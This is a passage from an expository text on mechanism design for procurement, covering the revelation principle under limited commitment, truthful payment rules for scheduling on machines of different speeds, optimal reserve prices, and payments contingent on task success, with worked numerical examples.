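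A weaker form of the principle holds with a single worker. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that the buyer can still use a direct mechanism in which the truth is one of the worker's best reports, but the worker may not always give it. In the example, suppose both costs are equally likely and a worker with a cost of 40 reports 70 one time in three. A report of 70 then leaves a one-in-four chance that the cost is 40, so a buyer who values the job at 100 still does better to offer 70 next year, for a certain gain of 30, than to offer 40, for an average gain of 15.

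Even the weaker form can fail when several workers have private information, as is usual in auctions. According to *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2008), payments between the parties restore it in Bester and Strausz's setting, but not when two or more agents have private information.

Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore truthful reporting by controlling what the buyer learns. The worker reports its type privately to a device, and the buyer sees only the device's output, which is a belief about the worker. In the example, the device could output "one chance in four that the cost is 40" after every report of 70 and after a third of the reports of 40. The buyer then has the same information as when the worker lied a third of the time, but the worker now reports honestly. Doval and Skreta prove that such mechanisms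 can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the repeated relationship between a designer and one privately informed agent. Besides satisfying the usual two constraints, the designer must ensure that whatever the buyer does later is in the buyer's interest, given the belief it then holds. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a seller who cannot commit to its effort after an auction, with a trusted mediator who runs the auction and decides what becomes public. The theorem is of little practical help to a buyer without such a mediator.

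The buyer may also break the rules of the current auction, for instance by inventing a rival bid of 41 after opening a bid of 40. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) argues that bidders who expect this will bid as if they were in a first-price auction, so they will not report truthfully even if the stated rules make it optimal to do so. An open auction with a moving price is both truthful and credible, but it may need any number of rounds. Ferreira and Weinberg reduce this to two rounds in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), where an auctioneer could profit from cheating only by breaking standard cryptography. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers an auctioneer who secretly offers one bidder different rules that benefit them both, and finds that even a first-price auction may not be safe from such deals.

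### When the buyer does not know the prior

The buyer has to know how costs are distributed to run the direct first-price auction, because the formula $(1+r)/2$ comes from the uniform distribution. Suppose that low costs are more common, so that a rival's cost exceeds $z$ with probability $(1-z)^2$ instead of $1-z$. A worker with a cost of 0.4 that reports honestly then wins with probability 0.36 and has an expected profit of 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.108. Reporting 0.2 would raise its expected profit to 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128, so it has an incentive to underreport its cost.

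In an ordinary first-price auction, workers who know the new distribution bid $(1+2c)/3$, so the cheaper one still wins, and the buyer doesn't need to know anything about costs. Feng, Hartline and Li explain the general problem in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021): equilibrium strategies depend on the prior, so a truthful mechanism built from them does too. Dominant strategies don't depend on the prior, so the dominant-strategy version of the principle avoids this problem.

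How much can a buyer lose by insisting on truthful reports? Feng and Hartline proposed a measure, the revelation gap, in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (2018). For each possible prior, compare what a fixed mechanism achieves with what the best mechanism designed for that prior would achieve. The lowest of these ratios is the mechanism's guarantee. Let $\rho_{\text{all}}$ be the best guarantee that any mechanism offers and $\rho_{\text{truthful}}$ the best among direct mechanisms that are truthful under every prior. In the form that Hartline uses, the gap is

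$$1 - \frac{\rho_{\text{truthful}}}{\rho_{\text{all}}}.$$

| Setting and goal | Best truthful guarantee | Best guarantee overall | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer and one seller, gains from trade | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |
| One item, buyers with the same known budget, welfare | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| One customer, a seller with one sample of customers' values, revenue | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

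The total gap in the first row arises in what amounts to procurement from a single worker, when both the buyer's value $v$ and the worker's cost $c$ are private. If a coin toss decides which of the two names a take-it-or-leave-it price, whoever names it gets at least as much as under any other mechanism. Each side names the price half the time, so together they get at least half of what they would get under the best mechanism for that prior.

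Without a subsidy, a mechanism that is truthful under every prior cannot guarantee any positive probability of trade when the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the worker's cost $c$. Such a mechanism must be DSIC, because some priors put all the probability on a single pair of types. Suppose that trade happens with probability at least $\rho$ whenever $v$ exceeds $c$, and that the probability is exactly $\rho$ for a value of 100 and a cost of 40. The buyer could claim a value just above 40 and still trade with probability at least $\rho$ at a price of about 40, so it must earn at least $60\rho$ by being honest. The worker could claim a cost just below 100, so it must also earn at least $60\rho$ by being honest. The trade creates only $60\rho$ in total, so $\rho$ must be zero.

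In the one-customer setting, Hartline describes a seller who has seen one draw from the distribution of customers' values and offers the item at 0.824 times that draw, without revealing it. The customer knows the distribution and accepts if her value is at least 0.824 times the average draw. The outcome therefore depends on her knowledge of the distribution, which it would not if she reported only her value.

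In theory, a buyer who doesn't know the prior can do as well as one who does by asking the workers for it and checking their answers against one another. Hartline takes this as a sign that the model has become unrealistic, not as a recommendation. The size of the revelation gap therefore depends partly on what the analyst allows the buyer to ask.

The proof also assumes that a worker can claim to be any type. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) gives a version for workers whose possible reports depend on what the buyer can verify.

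### When truth is not the only equilibrium

Under the revelation principle, truth-telling is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be others, even in the second-price auction. Suppose that worker B always reports 0 and worker A always reports 100, the most the buyer will pay. B wins and receives 100. A could win only by matching or undercutting B, and would then receive nothing for the work, so it has no reason to change its report. The buyer pays 100 for a job worth 100, and the worker with the lower cost may well be idle. This equilibrium is fragile, since A would lose nothing by reporting its true cost and could gain if B raised its report. The same argument does not extend to BIC mechanisms, where truthful reporting is guaranteed to be best only if the others are expected to be truthful.

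Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that restricting attention to truthful direct mechanisms is harmless in every environment only if the designer ranks mechanisms by their best equilibrium payoff. This means assuming that participants will play the designer's favourite equilibrium. The result covers all rules for ranking mechanisms that reduce the set of equilibrium payoffs to a single number, provided that the number lies between the worst and best payoffs and varies continuously with the set.

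The proof uses a game with two workers, each of whom has one of two equally likely types. Each worker gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The buyer gets 100 if both are truthful, 60 if both lie and 40 if only one lies. Both workers telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. There are also equilibria in which each worker lies half the time, and the buyer's expected payoff is 25 + 15 + 20 = 60. A buyer who judges a mechanism by the midpoint of its best and worst equilibria would value this one at 80.

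Now give each worker one extra message, C, with these payoffs to the worker:

| Worker's message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

In every column, sending C is better than lying, so nobody lies. Once the column for lying is removed, telling the truth is better than sending C. The only equilibrium is therefore the truthful one, and the buyer is certain to get 100. Nobody sends C, but including it removes the bad equilibria. The standard proof of the revelation principle discards unused messages like C, which brings the bad equilibria back.

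No direct mechanism can achieve this. To earn 100 for certain, the buyer needs a different outcome for every pair of types. Each worker has only two possible reports, one per type, and both are already in use, so neither can serve as C. Whitmeyer obtains the same result when each worker's payoff depends only on the outcome and its own type, so the result does not require the coordination built into this example.

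If the buyer does not know the prior, the principle also requires a worker of any given type to hold the same beliefs about its rivals under every prior that the buyer considers possible. When at least two workers have at least two possible types each, this condition holds only if the buyer considers just one prior possible, which means the buyer must know the prior after all. If the condition fails, the assumption about the favourite equilibrium is not enough to make the principle hold. But if the workers may report the prior along with their types, the principle needs only that assumption.

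Whitmeyer's last result is more encouraging for procurement, where the buyer can use money. Suppose the buyer knows the prior, types are independent, each worker cares only about its own type, the outcome and its payment, and payments can be as large as the buyer likes. Then for any equilibrium of any mechanism that workers are willing to join, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truth-telling and which gives the buyer almost the same expected payoff as the original equilibrium.

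The construction adds side payments that average zero when everyone is honest. Suppose two workers, A and B, each have a cost of 40 or 70 with equal probability. If their reports match, B pays A an amount $K$, and if they differ, A pays B the same amount. If B is honest, it reports each cost half the time, so A breaks even on the side payments on average whatever it reports. But if B reported 70 too often, A would gain by reporting 70 as well, and B would then want to switch to 40. With a large enough $K$, the workers in any equilibrium report each cost about as often as they would if they were honest.

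A worker could still match those frequencies by reporting 70 when its cost is 40 and 40 when its cost is 70. To rule this out, Whitmeyer first changes the original mechanism slightly so that reporting truthfully is strictly better for a worker than any lie when its rivals are honest. Because types are independent, a worker cares only about how often its rivals make each report, so truthful reporting is also strictly better when the rivals' reports merely have the same frequencies as honest ones. Because of the slight change, the buyer's payoff is only approximately the same.

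The side payments are risky for honest workers. In the example, one worker pays the other $K$ after every auction, even if both told the truth, and the payments cancel only on average. Whitmeyer's participation condition also applies only on average, so it allows an honest worker to lose far more than the job is worth. A worker that dislikes risk or has no money to lose would stay out.

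## Truthful payments when capability is a single number

The revelation principle lets a buyer search only among truthful direct mechanisms, but the buyer still needs to know which rules for assigning work can be made truthful by a suitable payment. When each worker's type is a single number, these are the rules under which a worker never gets more work by reporting a higher cost. Such a rule also determines the payments almost completely.

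Suppose machines differ only in speed and every job has a publicly known size. A machine of speed $s$ needs $1/s$ hours per unit of size. If an hour of running costs 1, the machine's cost per unit of work is $c = 1/s$, so a machine that completes half a unit an hour has a cost of 2. Reporting a speed therefore amounts to reporting a cost. *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (Archer and Tardos, 2001) sets the problem up this way. The hourly cost may differ between machines, as long as the buyer knows it.

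With the other workers' reports fixed, let $x(r)$ be the amount of work, or load, that a worker gets by reporting $r$, and let $p(r)$ be its payment. The graph of $x$ is the worker's load curve.

### Why the load cannot rise with the reported cost

Consider two possible costs, $c$ and a higher one, $c'$. A worker with either cost must not gain by reporting the other:

$$p(c) - c\,x(c) \ge p(c') - c\,x(c'),$$
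$$p(c') - c'\,x(c') \ge p(c) - c'\,x(c).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

$$(c' - c)\,[x(c) - x(c')] \ge 0.$$

Since $c'$ is the higher cost, $x(c)$ must be at least as large as $x(c')$.

Suppose a rule broke this condition by assigning 4 units to a worker who reports a cost of 1 per unit and 6 units to one who reports 2. A worker whose true cost is 2 will report truthfully only if reporting 2 pays at least 4 more than reporting 1, because the two extra units cost that worker 4. But a worker whose true cost is 1 can do the extra units for 2, and so will lie if the difference is more than 2. No payments can therefore make both workers report truthfully.

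Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, list several earlier versions of this result, the first by James Mirrlees in 1971. They also warn that comparing types two at a time may not be enough when a type consists of more than one number.

### The payment and the information rent

The same two inequalities also determine the payment. Write $U(c) = p(c) - c\,x(c)$ for the profit of an honest worker. Rearranging gives

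$$(c'-c)\,x(c') \;\le\; U(c) - U(c') \;\le\; (c'-c)\,x(c).$$

If the two costs are close together, the difference in profit is roughly the difference in cost times the load. Adding up many small steps gives the area under the load curve between any two costs, an argument that Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, used for bidders who are buying. If a worker that reports a high enough cost gets no work and no money, its profit is zero, so

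$$U(c) = \int_c^\infty x(u)\,du \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(r) = r\,x(r) + \int_r^\infty x(u)\,du.$$

This is the Archer and Tardos payment, which equals the reported cost times the load, plus the area under the load curve at costs above the report. The first part covers an honest worker's expenses. The second is the worker's information rent, the profit it keeps because the buyer doesn't know its cost.

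So far, this shows only that truthful payments must have this form. To see that they work whenever the load never rises with the report, compare a worker's honest profit with what it would earn by reporting some other cost $r$. The difference is

$$U(c) - [p(r) - c\,x(r)] = \int_c^r [x(u) - x(r)]\,du.$$

If $r$ is above $c$, every load $x(u)$ in the integral is at least $x(r)$, so the integral is at least zero. If $r$ is below $c$, the bracket is zero or negative, but the integral runs from $c$ down to $r$, so the result is again at least zero. In both cases, the worker cannot gain by lying.

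The payment rule stays truthful if the buyer adds any amount that doesn't depend on the worker's own report. For example, the buyer could drop the second term and instead subtract the area under the load curve to the left of the report. That rule would also be truthful, but every honest worker who received any work would lose money, so they wouldn't take part. A truthful rule under which honest workers never lose money exists only if the whole area under the load curve is finite.

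Some reasonable-looking rules fail this condition. Garimidi and colleagues spread work over several workers by giving each a share proportional to its report raised to a negative power. If the power is −1 and the only rival reports 1, a worker that reports $r$ gets $1/(1+r)$ of the work. This share falls so slowly that the area under the curve is infinite. A maximum bid makes the area finite, but the buyer may still pay a lot. With a maximum of 10 and two workers whose costs are both 1, each does half the work and receives $0.5 + \ln 5.5$, or about 2.20. The buyer pays about 4.41 in total, compared with 1 in a second-price auction.

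### Paying each unit at its critical value

In the second-price auction, the load is 1 if the worker's report is below the lowest rival report $m$, and 0 if it is above. The area under the load curve from a winning report $r$ up to $m$ is $m - r$, so the payment is $r + (m - r) = m$, which is the second-lowest report overall.

The payment is the worker's critical value, the highest report with which it could still have won. This holds for any monotone rule under which a worker either wins or loses, even if the lowest report doesn't always win. Suppose the buyer adds 20 to worker A's report before comparing it with B's. If A reports 40 and B reports 70, A still wins and receives 50, because it would have lost with any report above 50.

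*Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) relies on the same principle in a less obvious rule. For each task, the rule multiplies the square of each machine's reported time by a random number and assigns the task to the eligible machine with the lowest result. Once the random numbers are drawn, a machine that wins a task would also win it by reporting a shorter time, so threshold payments make the rule truthful.

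When a worker can receive different amounts of work, each unit has its own critical value. Suppose that a worker gets a load of 10 if it reports a cost below 2, a load of 4 if it reports between 2 and 5, and nothing above 5. This could happen if there were two jobs, of sizes 4 and 6, and the worker lost the larger job at a report of 2 and the smaller one at a report of 5. A worker with a cost of 1 that reports honestly receives

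$$1 \times 10 + (2-1) \times 10 + (5-2) \times 4 = 32.$$

The worker is paid 32 and the work costs it 10, so it keeps 22. The payment also equals 5 for each of the four units the worker would lose by reporting 5, plus 2 for each of the six it would lose by reporting 2.

If this worker reports 3, its load drops to 4 and its payment to $3 \times 4 + 2 \times 4 = 20$. It then keeps 16, which is 6 less than before, because it gave up six units that each earned it 1. A worker whose true cost is 3 might instead be tempted to understate its cost. If it reported 1, it would collect 32, but ten units would cost it 30, so it would keep only 2. Reporting honestly earns it $20 - 12 = 8$.

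| True cost | Profit from reporting below 2 | Profit from reporting between 2 and 5 | Profit from reporting above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | −28 | −4 | 0 |

A worker's report affects its payment only by changing the load. A worker with a cost of 1 gains nothing by reporting 1.9, because it would still receive 32.

The formulas also hold on average for BIC mechanisms if the workers' costs are independent, with the expected load in place of $x$. In the first-price auction with two workers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a worker with cost $c$ wins with probability $1-c$. Its rent is the area under that line from $c$ to 1, which is $(1-c)^2/2$. For a cost of 0.4 this is 0.18, the same profit the worker earned earlier by bidding 0.7. The worker has the same chance of winning in the second-price auction, and therefore the same rent, so both auctions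 cost the buyer 2/3 on average. The buyer's average payment depends only on who gets the work and on the profit of the highest-cost type, a result Myerson calls the revenue-equivalence theorem.

### Scheduling jobs on machines of different speeds

A buyer with many jobs may want to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. If each machine has only one private speed, a truthful mechanism can achieve the shortest possible makespan. Archer and Tardos choose an optimal schedule and break ties by a fixed rule. When a machine claims to be slower, the schedule changes only if the claim would make that machine the bottleneck, and the machine then gets less work. If each of $m$ machines instead has a separate private speed for each task, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a makespan less than $m$ times the shortest. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*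 (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that randomised truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee better than $(m+1)/2$ times the shortest.

The difficulty with a single speed is computational. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can always find it unless P = NP. Fast algorithms can get close, but small changes in a reported speed can alter their schedules in ways that break monotonicity.

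Archer and Tardos show this with a greedy algorithm that takes the jobs from largest to smallest and gives each to the machine that would finish it first. Suppose the jobs have sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1, and machines A and B have speeds 1.01 and 1. A gets the large job and B gets both small ones. If A claims a speed of 0.99 instead, the assignments swap and A's load rises from 2 to 2.2. The extra payment for reporting 0.99 would have to be at least 0.202 to keep a machine of that speed honest, but at most 0.198 to keep a machine of speed 1.01 honest, so no payments can make the algorithm truthful. The honest greedy schedule still finishes only about 1% later than the best one, which gives the two small jobs to A.

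More accurate algorithms have the same problem. A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, is a family of algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of the best result, and whose running time stays manageable as the number of jobs grows. To save time, the usual schemes for scheduling treat jobs of similar size as identical and very small jobs as if they could be divided freely. A machine that reports a slower speed may then get a bundle that looks no larger after rounding but contains more work. Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011) show in *Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents* that the problem also arises because the set of schedules these algorithms consider changes with the reported speeds.

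The first fast truthful mechanism for any number of machines, by Archer and Tardos, guarantees a makespan at most three times the shortest possible. It first computes a time $T$ that no schedule can beat and gives each machine a bin that holds as much work as the machine could do in time $T$. It then fills the bins in order, starting with the largest jobs and the fastest machine, and splits a job between bins when it doesn't fit. Finally, it assigns each split job to one machine at random, with probabilities equal to the fractions of the job in each bin. Each machine gets at most two split jobs in addition to the whole jobs in its bin, and each split job is no larger than the bin, which gives the factor of 3.

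Always giving a split job to the faster of its two machines would keep the schedule within a factor of 2 of the shortest possible, but it would not be monotone. A machine that reports a slightly higher cost can increase $T$ just enough for part of another job to spill into its bin, and would then get the whole job. With random assignment, a machine's expected load equals the work in its bin. If the machine claims to be half as fast, $T$ at most doubles, so its bin cannot grow. The randomness only keeps the expected load monotone and does not shorten the schedule. The mechanism is therefore truthful in expectation, which is enough for workers that care only about average profit. The buyer's total payment exceeds the machines' expected costs by at most a logarithmic factor, unless one machine has most of the processing power.

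Aaron Archer later reduced the factor to 2. Deterministic mechanisms, which are truthful without any assumption about attitudes to risk, improved from a factor of 5 to 3 and then to 2.8. In work first presented in 2008, Dhangwatnotai and colleagues gave a randomised scheme that gets as close to the shortest makespan as the buyer likes. The scheme first fixes a collection of ways to divide the jobs into bundles, without using the machines' speeds. For each division, it assigns the smallest bundle to the slowest machine, the next smallest to the next slowest, and so on. It then picks the division with the shortest makespan. If a machine claims to be slower and the division stays the same, it can only move down the ranking to a smaller bundle. If the division changes, this is because the slower report created a bottleneck, and the new division gives the machine no more work than before.

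In *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines*, Christodoulou and Kovács (2009) remove the randomness. They keep the exact sizes of jobs within each group, fix the order in which machines receive them, and use the tiny jobs to fill up the fastest machines. In *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines*, Epstein, Levin and van Stee (2012) avoid rounding and extend the result to other goals, such as giving the least busy machine as much work as possible. For these goals, requiring truthfulness doesn't worsen the guarantee a fast algorithm can offer.

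For some goals, the best schedule can give a machine less work when it becomes faster. Suppose the buyer wants to minimize the sum of the jobs' finishing times, weighted by importance, and has one job of size 1 and weight 1 and another of size 1.1 and weight 0.4. When the two machines have similar speeds, the best schedule gives the more important job to the faster one. A machine that becomes faster than its rival therefore swaps the larger job for the smaller one, so its load falls. Archer and Tardos prove that, for this goal, no truthful mechanism can guarantee a weighted sum below $2/\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.15) times the minimum, even with unlimited computing time.

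The mechanisms above also need to know all the jobs in advance, but in a cloud market jobs keep arriving after the machines have reported their speeds. *Online Selfish Load Balancing* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2024) assigns each job at random among the machines that are fast enough for it, with faster machines more likely to get it. If the placement of later jobs depended heavily on earlier ones, a machine that reported a higher speed might gain work at first but lose more later. The mechanism is truthful in expectation, and its guarantee worsens with the logarithm of the number of machines, whereas the best earlier guarantee for an arbitrary number of machines worsened in proportion to that number.

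All of these mechanisms set payments from the reports alone. A buyer that can watch the machines work and pay afterwards has stronger tools.

### The auction that leaves the buyer with the most

Suppose now that the buyer has one job worth $v$ and wants to maximise $v$ minus what it pays. Myerson solved the corresponding problem for a seller, and the procurement version is its mirror image. Let $F(c)$ be the probability that a worker's cost is at most $c$, let $f(c)$ be the density, and let $X(c)$ be the worker's chance of getting the job. If the worker with the highest possible cost $\bar c$ makes no profit, the expected payment is

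$$\int \Big[c\,X(c) + \int_c^{\bar c} X(u)\,du\Big] f(c)\,dc \;=\; \int \Big[c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}\Big] X(c)\,f(c)\,dc.$$

The two sides are equal because a chance of winning at cost $u$ adds to the rent of every worker with a lower cost, and the probability of a lower cost is $F(u)$. A worker's virtual cost, $c + F(c)/f(c)$, is its actual cost plus the extra rent the buyer must leave to lower-cost types in order to hire it. The buyer does best by hiring the worker with the lowest virtual cost, if that virtual cost is below $v$, and paying that worker its critical value.

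When costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, $F(c)/f(c) = c$, so the virtual cost is $2c$ and the buyer should hire only workers whose cost is below $v/2$. If all the workers' costs follow this distribution, the best mechanism is a second-price auction with a reserve price of $v/2$, the most the buyer will pay.

This means turning down some worthwhile trades. Suppose the job is worth 100 to the buyer and there is one worker, whose cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. With a reserve price of 50, the buyer hires the worker half the time and makes 50 each time, or 25 on average. It refuses a worker with a cost of 70, although hiring that worker would create 30 of value. Raising the price to 60 would add a 10% chance of a hire that earns the buyer 40, an average gain of 4. But the buyer would also pay 10 more in the 50% of cases where the worker would have accepted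 50, an average loss of 5. At a price of 100, the buyer would always hire the worker but make no profit.

A buyer can still gain from setting a reserve price when workers compete. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, calculates that a seller facing two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 raises its average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 with a reserve of 1/2. By the same calculation, a buyer with a job worth 100 and two workers with costs uniform between 0 and 100 raises its average profit from 33.3 to 41.7 with a reserve of 50, although the job is left undone a quarter of the time. The best reserve stays at 50 with more workers, but the chance that every cost exceeds it falls to about 3% with five.

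How often the buyer refuses depends on the range of costs. If costs are uniform between 40 and 70, the virtual cost is $2c - 40$, which reaches 100 only at a cost of 70, so a buyer with a job worth 100 turns nobody away. The rule also extends to repeated purchases. In *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Procurement*, a buyer planning over two periods buys in a given period only if the virtual surplus in that period is positive, using a standard auction with a reserve price.

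A reserve price works only if the buyer can commit to it. If workers expect the buyer to offer 75 after they turn down 50, some will wait for the higher offer even though they would otherwise have accepted 50.

When workers' costs follow different distributions, the best auction may not choose the cheapest worker. Suppose A's cost is uniform between 0 and 100 and B's is uniform between 40 and 100, so their virtual costs are $2c$ and $2c - 40$. If A's cost is 48 and B's is 65, their virtual costs are 96 and 90. B wins and receives 68, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. A must be at least 20 cheaper than B to get the job. This handicap lets the buyer limit A's rent, which would otherwise be large because A is often much cheaper than B.

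Ranking workers by virtual cost is truthful only if virtual cost rises with actual cost. Suppose a worker's cost has a 20% chance of lying between 0 and 50 and an 80% chance of lying between 50 and 100, and is spread evenly within each range. The virtual cost is almost 100 just below a cost of 50 and drops to 62.5 just above it. A worker with a cost of 49 would therefore lose to one with a cost of 51, and would do better to exaggerate their cost. Myerson solves this by giving all costs in a range around the drop the same priority and breaking ties at random.

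Monotonicity also constrains a buyer that worries about quality. If cheap workers tend to do poor work, the buyer might like to give them less work, but at best it can treat the cheapest workers alike. Zhang describes Lopomo and colleagues' auction as a second-price auction with a reserve price and a minimum bid. It is optimal when the buyer's virtual surplus has a single peak.

The buyer needs to know the distribution of costs to choose the reserve price, but critical-value payments keep the auction DSIC even if the buyer gets the distribution wrong. The mistake only lowers the buyer's profit, for instance if it sets a reserve of 50 when nobody can do the job for less than 60.

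When workers' costs are correlated, the buyer can sometimes eliminate the rent altogether. Myerson gives an example for a seller, which can be adapted to a buyer with a job worth 100 and two workers whose costs are each 0 or 90. Both costs are 0 with probability 1/3, both are 90 with probability 1/3, and otherwise they differ. The worker that gets the job is paid its reported cost. A worker that reports 90 must also accept a bet in which it pays 30 if the other reports 0 and receives 15 if the other reports 90. If both report honestly, a worker with a cost of 90 breaks even on the bet on average, because its rival is twice as likely to have a cost of 90 as a cost of 0. A worker with a cost of 0 that reported 90 would usually lose the bet, and its average loss would cancel what it could gain by exaggerating. The buyer therefore keeps the entire average surplus of 70. But the workers must be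 willing to take the risk, and the mechanism has another equilibrium in which both always report 90.

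## Paying on results when reliability or speed is private

In a second-price auction, the winner's payment depends only on the reports, so the buyer can fix it before any work starts. This is enough to get truthful reports when workers differ only in cost. If they also differ in their chance of success, a payment based on reports alone gives them no reason to report that chance truthfully. The buyer can instead make an execution-contingent payment, which depends on what happened when the worker attempted the task.

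### Why the usual payment fails

The second-price auction is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the assignment with the highest total reported value. The mechanism pays each worker the value that everyone else, including the buyer, gets from that assignment, minus the most they could have had without that worker. The worker's profit, which is the payment minus the worker's own cost, then equals the total value for everyone minus an amount the worker cannot influence. The worker therefore earns the most when the mechanism finds the best assignment, and an honest report lets it do so.

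The method works only if everyone else's value depends on the assignment and not on the worker's type. Let $V$ be the value of a completed task, $p$ a worker's probability of completing it and $c$ the cost of an attempt. Hiring this worker is worth $pV$ to the buyer, who doesn't know $p$ and so uses the declared probability $\hat p$. The VCG payment becomes $\hat p V - W$, where $W$ is the highest declared net value, $\hat p V - \hat c$, among the other workers. This is the film company's rule, under which contractor Y could earn an extra 30 by overstating its reliability.

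### Replacing the declared probability with the result

Porter and colleagues solve the problem by replacing the declared probability in the VCG formula with the actual result. The buyer hires the worker with the highest declared net value, or nobody if every net value is negative. $W$ is again the highest net value among the other workers, or zero if none is positive. The hired worker receives $V - W$ if it completes the task and pays the buyer $W$ if it fails. The other workers receive nothing. In effect, the hired worker pays $W$ for the job in either case and receives the task's full value, $V$, if it completes it.

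A worker with true probability $p$ and true cost $c$ that gets the job expects

$$p\,(V - W) + (1-p)(-W) - c \;=\; pV - c - W.$$

The worker's own declarations do not appear in this expression, so they affect only whether it gets the job. The argument for the second-price auction then applies, with net value in place of cost. By reporting honestly, the worker wins the job when $pV - c$ is above $W$ and avoids it when the job would bring an expected loss. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and an honest worker never expects to lose money by taking part.

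Porter and colleagues also show that the buyer cannot lose money. If the work succeeds, the buyer gets work worth $V$ and pays the worker $V - W$. If it fails, the buyer gets no value from the work and collects $W$ from the worker. The buyer ends up with $W$ in both cases, even if the hired worker lied.

In their example, the task is worth 210 and there are three workers:

| Worker | Cost | Probability of success | Net value |
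|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

When everyone is honest, worker 3 gets the job and $W$ is 110. Worker 3 receives 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails, so it expects

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 110 - 60 = 19,$$

which is the difference between its own net value and that of worker 2.

Now suppose that worker 1 claims to be certain of success. Its declared net value rises to 180, so it gets the job, and $W$ is now worker 3's 129. Worker 1 receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. It expects

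$$0.5 \times 81 - 0.5 \times 129 - 30 = -54.$$

Under the VCG formula, the same lie would have brought worker 1 a certain payment of 81 and a profit of 51.

Only the declared net value matters, as in the language-model auction of Chen and colleagues, so a worker can overstate its probability and its cost together without changing its contract. This makes the declared probabilities less reliable than the ranking if a buyer wants to use them for something else, such as deciding whether to arrange a backup.

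### Who pays for failure

Worker 3 makes 40 when it succeeds. One time in ten it fails and loses 170 (the 110 it owes the buyer plus the 60 it spent on the attempt), even if it was honest and did its best. Porter and colleagues admit that such fines may be undesirable and that they do not know how to avoid them or minimise the workers' risk.

The buyer must also be able to collect the fines. Suppose worker 1 has no money and the law does not let the buyer pursue it for the fine. If it claims to be certain of success, it receives 81 half the time and pays nothing otherwise, so it expects 40.5 − 30 = 10.5 and has a reason to lie. The buyer then expects 64.5 instead of 110. Requiring a deposit would restore the incentive to report truthfully, but it would exclude workers who cannot raise one.

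The buyer could offset the fines by paying each worker a fixed sum in advance. To keep workers honest, this sum cannot depend on a worker's own report, so the buyer must pay it even to workers who do not get the job. In the example, covering the possible fines would cost 110 for worker 3 and 129 for each of the other two. The total is 368, for a task with a net value of 129.

*Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (2016) caps the fine in a related problem, where people compete to reserve a resource and may then not turn up. Each person bids the largest no-show penalty they would accept, up to a cap, and anyone willing to accept the full penalty can also offer an advance payment. The highest bidder wins on the terms of the second-highest bid, and bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy. The mechanism still works with a cap because people who would all accept the largest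 penalty can compete on the advance payment. However, these bidders want the resource and are willing to pay for it, whereas a worker with no money to pay a fine could not make the advance payment either.

Farhadi, Chli and Jennings (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents*, object that execution-contingent versions of VCG leave some honest workers regretting that they took part. In their auction, the buyer has a deadline and may hire several providers for the same task. The buyer starts with some providers and adds another only when the chance of the current ones finishing in time falls below a threshold. No provider regrets taking part, and the buyer gets the highest expected profit that a truthful auction allows. But the auction removes the fines by assuming that only providers' costs are private and that the buyer already knows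 how reliable and fast each provider is likely to be.

### Workers and buyers who dislike risk

The proof of truthfulness relies on workers valuing a 90% chance of winning 40 and a 10% chance of losing 170 at the expected value, 19. Suppose worker 3 counts a loss two and a half times as heavily as a gain of the same size. It then values the contract at 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 425 = −6.5. It would do better to exaggerate its cost so that worker 2 gets the job, which would reduce the total value created from 129 to 110.

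Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, work out exactly how much this kind of payment depends on attitudes to risk. They let every participant have a value for every assignment, and the value may depend on everyone's chance of success. Payment on results makes honesty an ex post equilibrium for all possible types if and only if each participant is risk-neutral about each worker's success. If $v(p)$ is a participant's value when a worker succeeds with probability $p$, this means that

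$$v(p) = p\,v(1) + (1-p)\,v(0),$$

with the other workers' probabilities held fixed. The condition allows a value such as $p_1 p_2 V$, where the buyer needs two workers to succeed, because this is linear in each probability separately.

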